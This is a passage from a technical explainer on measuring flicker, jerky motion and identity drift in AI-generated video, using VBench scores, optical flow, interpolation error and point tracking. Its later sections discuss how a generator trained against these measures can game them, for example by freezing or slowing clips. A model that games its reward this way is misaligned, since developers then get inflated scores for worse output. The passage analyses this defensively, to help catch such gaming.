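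$$D = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \mathrm{mean}\,|f_{t+1} - f_t|.$$

The supplement to *VBench* (2024) averages $D$ over a generator's clips and converts it to a score, $(255 - D)/255$, so that higher is better. Its example of mild flicker scores 99.68% and its example of serious flicker 96.01%. The scores differ by less than four percentage points, although they correspond to average changes of 0.8 and 10.2 grey levels per frame.

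Motion also changes pixels, so $D$ would count a passing car as flicker. VBench avoids this by measuring flicker only in still scenes. It uses prompts that describe such scenes and discards any clip that contains motion. According to Inbasekar and colleagues, this filtering is why VBench needs 25 clips per prompt for flicker, compared with five for its other dimensions.

Measuring only still scenes assumes that a generator that flickers there also flickers when things move. VBench tested this by asking people to compare the flicker of four generators in still, slightly moving and moving clips. The results for any two of these sets had a correlation of about 99%. But the test covered only four generators, and none had been trained against a frame sampler. A test on still scenes would also miss the jerky wave in the earlier trade-off example, because that fault needs movement.

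Even in a still scene, $D$ can't distinguish flicker from a steady change of light. The second difference can, because it measures how much the change itself changes. For brightness $b_t$, it is

$$b_{t+1} - 2b_t + b_{t-1}.$$

The table applies both measures to four invented series of six frames, ignoring plus and minus signs.

| Scene | Brightness | Mean raw difference | Mean second difference |
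|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 100, 110, 100, 110, 100, 110 | 10 | 20 |
| Steady fade | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | 10 | 0 |
| Lamp switched on | 100, 100, 100, 110, 110, 110 | 2 | 5 |
| Frozen picture | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 |

At the second frame of the flickering series, for example, the second difference is 100 − 220 + 100 = −20. The raw difference is the same for the flicker and the fade, and VBench would convert it to 96.1%, about the score of its example of serious flicker. The second difference separates the two, but it also flags the lamp. The six numbers don't show whether somebody pressed a switch, so a developer should compare clips made from the same prompts before and after training instead of looking for zero.

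### Why averaging errors frame by frame hides flicker

Many quality measures score each frame separately and average the scores. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (Dave, Patkuri and colleagues, 2026) explains why such measures can't detect fluctuation. The paper's method compresses video by dropping the parts of the latent that hardly change from one step to the next, and a small network fills them back in. A patch of wall may therefore come from stored data at one moment and from the network's estimate at the next. Both versions can look fine, but the switch between them shows as flicker.

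Suppose one restored patch is 2 grey levels too bright in every frame, while another alternates between 2 levels too bright and 2 levels too dark. The average size of the error is 2 in both patches. But from one frame to the next, the error changes by 0 in the first patch and by 4 in the flickering one.

Dave and colleagues measure exactly this change. If $x_t$ is the original frame, $\hat{x}_t$ the restored one and $e_t = \hat{x}_t - x_t$ the error, their flicker measure is

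$$\mathcal{F} = \lVert e_{t+1} - \mathcal{W}(e_t) \rVert_1,$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ shifts the errors along with the moving objects. They applied it to 30 clips, first with the complete latent and then with 37% of it dropped.

| Region | Complete latent | 37% dropped | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 1.19 | 2.16 | 81% |
| Moving | 3.92 | 5.36 | 37% |
| Whole picture | 3.04 | 4.28 | 41% |

Dropping part of the latent added proportionally more flicker in still regions, where viewers notice it most. PSNR, a standard measure that compares each frame with the original, also got worse, but it can't show whether the errors stayed steady or fluctuated from frame to frame.

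In the left-hand column, where nothing was dropped, encoding and decoding the clips already caused 71% of the final flicker. That autoencoder compresses time fourfold, like those of many current generators, so part of the flicker in a generated clip may come from the decoder. Post-training the generator can do little about that part.

### Removing movement from the comparison

A clip made from a text prompt has no original, so there is no error $e_t$ to measure. A program can instead predict each frame by moving the pixels of the previous one. It first estimates the optical flow, which *TLB-VFI* (2025) defines as the movement of each pixel from frame to frame. It then shifts, or warps, frame $t$ along this flow and measures what still differs:

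$$D_{\text{flow}} = \mathrm{mean}\,|f_{t+1} - \mathcal{W}(f_t)|.$$

If a dog walks across the picture, the raw difference is large along its outline in every frame. Warping removes most of that difference and leaves any shimmer in the dog's coat. The measure is therefore suitable for clips with motion, which VBench's flicker test leaves out.

Some pixels have no counterpart in the next frame because something has moved in front of them. The program finds these by also computing the flow backwards, and it ignores any pixel that doesn't return to roughly where it started. Dave and colleagues use the same check because scene movement would otherwise dominate their measure.

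But the check can also make the program miss a real fault. If a cup vanishes between two frames, its pixels have no counterpart either, so the program may ignore the region where the cup was. The share of ignored pixels is therefore worth recording for each pair of frames. If it rises suddenly although nothing in the scene is moving fast, something has probably appeared or disappeared.

Shadows, reflections, flames and rippling water change without following the movement of any surface, so $D_{\text{flow}}$ counts them as flicker. Errors in the flow also raise the measured flicker. Strong flicker can cause such errors, because many flow methods match pixels partly by brightness.

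### Dropping frames and predicting them

VBench measures smoothness by testing how well the odd-numbered frames can be predicted from their neighbours. It removes the odd-numbered frames, uses an interpolation network to generate replacements from the remaining frames, and compares the replacements with the originals. It converts the average pixel difference to a score in the same way as for flicker. The supplement's example of smooth motion scores 96.04% and its example of erratic motion scores 88.47%.

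The method relies on the assumption that over a few frames, things move at a constant speed or with constant acceleration. In a still scene with changing light, the network would roughly average the two neighbours, and the error would be

$$\left| b_t - \frac{b_{t-1}+b_{t+1}}{2} \right|,$$

which is half the second difference. The flickering series above would have an error of 10 and the fade an error of 0.

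A bouncing ball or a clapping hand breaks the assumption, but neither is a fault in the video. The network also has trouble with hair, spray and other fine detail, and its mistakes lower the generator's score.

Averaging over the whole clip can hide a serious fault. Suppose the cup that jumps across the table between frames 20 and 21 covers 1% of the picture and differs from the table by 100 grey levels. The network predicts frame 21 from frames 20 and 22 and might place the cup halfway. The prediction is then wrong in two places, each covering 1% of the picture, so the average error in that frame is 2 grey levels. This adds 0.05 levels to the average over the 40 predicted frames of an 81-frame clip and lowers the score by 0.02 percentage points.

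Such a small drop would go unnoticed. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports an average smoothness of 98.88% for the generator Wan, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. That average corresponds to an error of 2.9 grey levels in an ordinary frame, so even the score for frame 21 might not stand out. The largest patch error would stand out, because the small patch containing the cup is wrong by 100 grey levels. An audit for jumps should therefore record the largest patch error as well as the average.

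Stuttering clips cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, each picture stays on screen for nine frames. Only eight of the 40 predicted frames lie next to a jump, and the other 32 match their neighbours exactly. The raw difference is more useful here, because it is zero for 72 of the 80 pairs of neighbouring frames. A program that counts near-zero differences in a moving clip would catch the stutter. When a generator stutters, it may not repeat frames exactly, so the threshold for "near zero" would need testing.

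### Comparing a face or subject over time

To detect a change of identity, a network converts each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what the frame shows. Similar subjects have similar embeddings. VBench uses an image network called DINO because its features differ even between two members of the same class, such as two cows. If $d_t$ is the embedding of frame $t$, scaled to length 1, the score for subject consistency is

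$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{2}\left(d_0\cdot d_t + d_{t-1}\cdot d_t\right).$$

Each product is 1 for identical embeddings and smaller for different ones. In the supplement's examples, the score is 96.81% for a cow that keeps its appearance and 83.25% for one that doesn't.

Comparing each frame with the first detects different faults from comparing it with the previous one. In an invented example, a different face replaces the original partway through an 81-frame clip. Two pictures of the same face have a similarity of 1, and the replacement has a similarity of 0.5 to the original.

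| What happens to the face | Average similarity to frame 0 | Average similarity to the previous frame | VBench score | Lowest similarity to the previous frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly, ending at 0.77 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 96.0% | 1.000 |
| Another face in frames 40 to 43 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 98.1% | 0.5 |
| Another face from frame 41 on | 0.750 | 0.994 | 87.2% | 0.5 |

Comparing each frame with the previous one doesn't reveal slow drift. Dave and colleagues ran into the same problem when deciding which parts of a latent to drop. When they compared each step with the previous one, a slow change never crossed the threshold, so the error kept growing. Comparing each step with the last one they had kept worked better.

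The four-frame replacement is the fault a sparse judge is most likely to miss, and it also has the highest VBench score in the table. But the lowest similarity between any frame and the one before it shows the fault clearly. Recording the lowest value of each comparison would help developers catch both slow and sudden changes.

These measures also react to harmless changes. VBench computes the embedding from the whole frame, so a moving camera lowers the score. A person turning around also lowers it. If the subject enters after the first frame, comparing later frames with the first one means little.

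A face-recognition network can replace DINO in the same formula. The program crops the face first, which removes most of the influence of clothes and background. Such networks also learn to tolerate some change of pose, but they don't work when the face is too small or turned away. A badly distorted face may also go undetected. If the program skips frames where it detects no face, it would then leave out the worst frames and report a better average, so it should also report how many frames it skipped.

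### Following points through the clip

A point tracker picks spots, such as the handle of the cup, and estimates where each one is in every frame and whether it is visible. If $p_t$ is the position of a point, the second difference $p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1}$ is near zero while the point moves steadily and large when it jumps. A cup that jumps 300 pixels to the right gives +300 and then −300, even if it covers little of the picture. If all the points on an object become invisible in the same frame and nothing has passed in front of it, the object has probably vanished.

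Allen, Doersch and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos*, train an auto-encoder on the tracks to learn a compressed description of motion, which they use to compare clips. On synthetic videos, their measure was much more sensitive to disturbed timing than measures based on pixels or on features from action recognition. It also predicted people's ratings of temporal consistency and realism in generated videos better than a wide range of alternatives, and it can show where and when a clip goes wrong, which a single score can't.

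Trackers do badly on blank walls, smoke and water, which have few distinct points to follow. They may also switch to a similar object nearby. A collision can look like a fault, because both change a point's speed abruptly. The reward program in *Wan-R1* avoided part of this problem because each maze had a known correct path to compare with, which most prompts lack.

### How well the scores match human ratings

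Huang and colleagues compared VBench's scores with human preferences by calculating how often each generator won under each. The two win rates were highly correlated in every dimension. But they are averages for four generators from 2023 or earlier, and a score that ranks generators correctly may still be a poor guide to the quality of a single clip. The same limitation applies to judges that recognise the better generator.

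*DynaCue* (2026) tested whether existing scores could detect differences between groups of clips that people had rated differently. In each of its three comparisons, a different score did best:

- VBench's measure of movement did best on the VideoFeedback collection, where the groups differed in their ratings for temporal consistency.
- VideoScore's rating of temporal consistency did best on the Pika data.
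- VBench's motion smoothness did best on VideoGen-RewardBench, where people had chosen the clip with the better motion.

The VideoFeedback result is odd because the amount of movement doesn't measure consistency. A developer who validated a score on one of these collections could easily choose the wrong score for another.

Scores for current generators are also close to the maximum, which makes differences hard to see. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* compared Wan with four modified versions. On one set of prompts, all five scored between 97.3% and 97.7% for subject consistency, while the scores of individual clips had a standard deviation of about two points.

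With training, people can rate these qualities fairly consistently. For *MotionInsight* (2026), 21 annotators rated a chosen object's motion for consistency, continuity and physical plausibility, with three annotators per clip. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also chose from 12 possible causes for each fault. Separate ratings for different faults, like these, would test the measures in this section better than a single overall preference would.

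### A frozen video passes most of these checks

The main objection to all these measures is that a clip in which nothing happens gets nearly perfect scores. Its neighbouring frames are identical, an interpolation network can predict them easily, its faces never change, and its tracked points never move. Huang and colleagues saw this in their own results and wrote that relatively static scenes can "cheat" to get high consistency scores.

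VBench therefore also measures movement, using a score it calls dynamic degree. A network estimates the optical flow between consecutive frames, and a program averages the largest 5% of the movements so that a small moving object still counts. The program then classifies the clip as moving or static. The table shows the percentage of moving clips for each of the four generators, along with their other scores.

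| Generator | Moving clips | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Flicker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideo | 42.2 | 92.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| LaVie | 49.7 | 91.4 | 96.4 | 98.3 |
| ModelScope | 66.4 | 89.9 | 95.8 | 98.3 |
| VideoCrafter | 89.7 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 97.6 |

The more a generator's clips move, the lower it scores on subject consistency and smoothness, without exception. Moving scenes are harder to generate, so gaming the metrics with stiller clips doesn't explain the whole pattern. The flicker score doesn't follow this order, probably because VBench computes it only on each generator's still clips.

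A generator could pass a yes/no test of movement by drifting the camera slightly. A better companion measure would be the strength of the optical flow, compared with its value for the same prompts before training. But jitter also produces flow, so a shaky clip can count as a lively one. A measure of whether the requested action took place is harder to satisfy without showing that action.

*EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether its reward has this weakness. The system generates first-person videos of tasks from a starting picture and an instruction. GPT-5.5 scores sampled frames from each clip on whether the task is complete, whether the surroundings stay the same and whether each event has a plausible cause. The total reward also includes visual quality. For the test, the researchers made a static clip by repeating a picture of the finished task.

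| Part of the reward | Score of the static clip |
|---|---|
| Visual match to the finished task | 0.82 |
| Plausible sequence of causes and effects | 0.21 |
| Same surroundings as at the start | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.44 |

Generated clips had a median total score of 0.68, so the static clip did poorly overall despite its high visual match. This supports checking progress as well as appearance, although the scores came from a vision-language model rather than low-level measurements.

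The test was also rather easy. A clip that repeats the final picture never shows the starting scene, which probably lowered its score for the surroundings. A generator that stalls is more likely to repeat its first picture, which would keep the surroundings intact and fail only on the task and its causes. Shen and colleagues didn't report testing such a clip. Their training also compares six clips for the same task, so a static clip that scored 0.44 would still get an above-average reward if most of the others scored lower.

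### Smooth motion that is physically wrong

Pairing the checks with a measure of movement doesn't help catch a fault that is smooth and consistent. For example, a glass might sink slowly through a solid table while keeping its shape. Its points would move at a steady speed, and an interpolation network could predict every frame.

A ball that falls with a third of normal gravity passes the motion smoothness test too, because its acceleration is constant, which fits the assumption built into interpolation networks. Yet the supplement to VBench presents motion smoothness partly as a check on whether movement follows physical law. A tracker could measure the ball's acceleration in pixels, but converting this to metres would also require the ball's distance from the camera.

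The same is true of other errors:

- A person drinks from a glass and the level of the water doesn't change.
- A door opens before anybody touches it.
- The prompt asks for an old man, and the clip shows the same young man from beginning to end.

Detecting these requires knowledge of what should happen. *VMBench* (2025) uses a trained network for this. The network estimates the probability $p_i$ that a clip belongs to each of five grades from bad to perfect, and the score is the average

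$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,G(i),$$

where the grades are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Such a network is itself a learned judge and needs the same tests with planted defects as any other. Low-level checks can narrow down what such a judge or a human reviewer has to look for, but they can't replace either one.

### Using a check in the reward or keeping it for an audit

A developer can add these measures to the reward or use them only to examine the result after training. Adding them to the reward is appealing because the unjudged frames then affect the score directly. In GRPO, comparing neighbouring frames adds little computation because the decoder has usually produced the whole clip already. With back-propagation, it is much more demanding because of the memory limits described earlier.

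A generator can also satisfy each check in an unwanted way. If the reward penalises the raw difference between frames, the generator can score higher by slowing the motion. Similarity to the first frame favours videos in which people never turn round, and optical flow and point tracks may favour smooth surfaces with little texture to follow.

A penalty with a limit would reduce this risk. If $R$ is the judge's score and $D$ one of the measures of fluctuation, the reward could be

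$$R' = R - \lambda \max(0,\, D - D_0),$$

where $D_0$ is a typical value for real videos with similar movement and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once $D$ is below $D_0$, slowing down further gains nothing. None of the studies discussed here tests this version for post-training, and the choice of $D_0$ would matter a great deal, since a fast dance and a still life need different limits.

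Dave and colleagues trained their compression network directly against fluctuation. They penalised any difference between the frame-to-frame changes of the restored video and those of the original. Real movement cancels out because it occurs in both, so freezing the video doesn't reduce the penalty. Flicker fell by only 0.7%, from 4.280 to 4.249, though the drop was consistent enough across the 30 clips that it was unlikely to be due to chance. Post-training from text prompts can't use the same penalty, because there is no original video to compare against.

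Once a measure is part of the reward, an improvement in it is no longer independent evidence of quality. In EgoForge, three of Shen and colleagues' measures contribute to the reward, so they don't count gains on those as evidence against reward hacking. They rely on measures outside the reward, such as the difference in optical flow between the generated video and a real recording of the task, which fell from 4.03 to 2.94 after training. People's ratings of smooth motion also rose, from 4.02 to 4.25 out of 5.

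The measures kept for the audit must also fail in different ways from those in the reward. The raw difference and the interpolation error both improve when a clip slows down, so if a generator learns to exploit one by slowing its clips, the other won't reveal it. It would be better to penalise flicker in training and keep point tracks, similarity to the first frame and the amount of movement for the audit. A developer who stores a value for every pair of frames can also use those values for the judged-frame gap test.

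If developers use an audit measure to choose among many checkpoints, it too gradually becomes a target, because the checkpoint with the best score may be the one that exploits the measure most. Developers can reserve a final set of prompts and at least one measure, or a group of human raters, for testing only the generator they choose.
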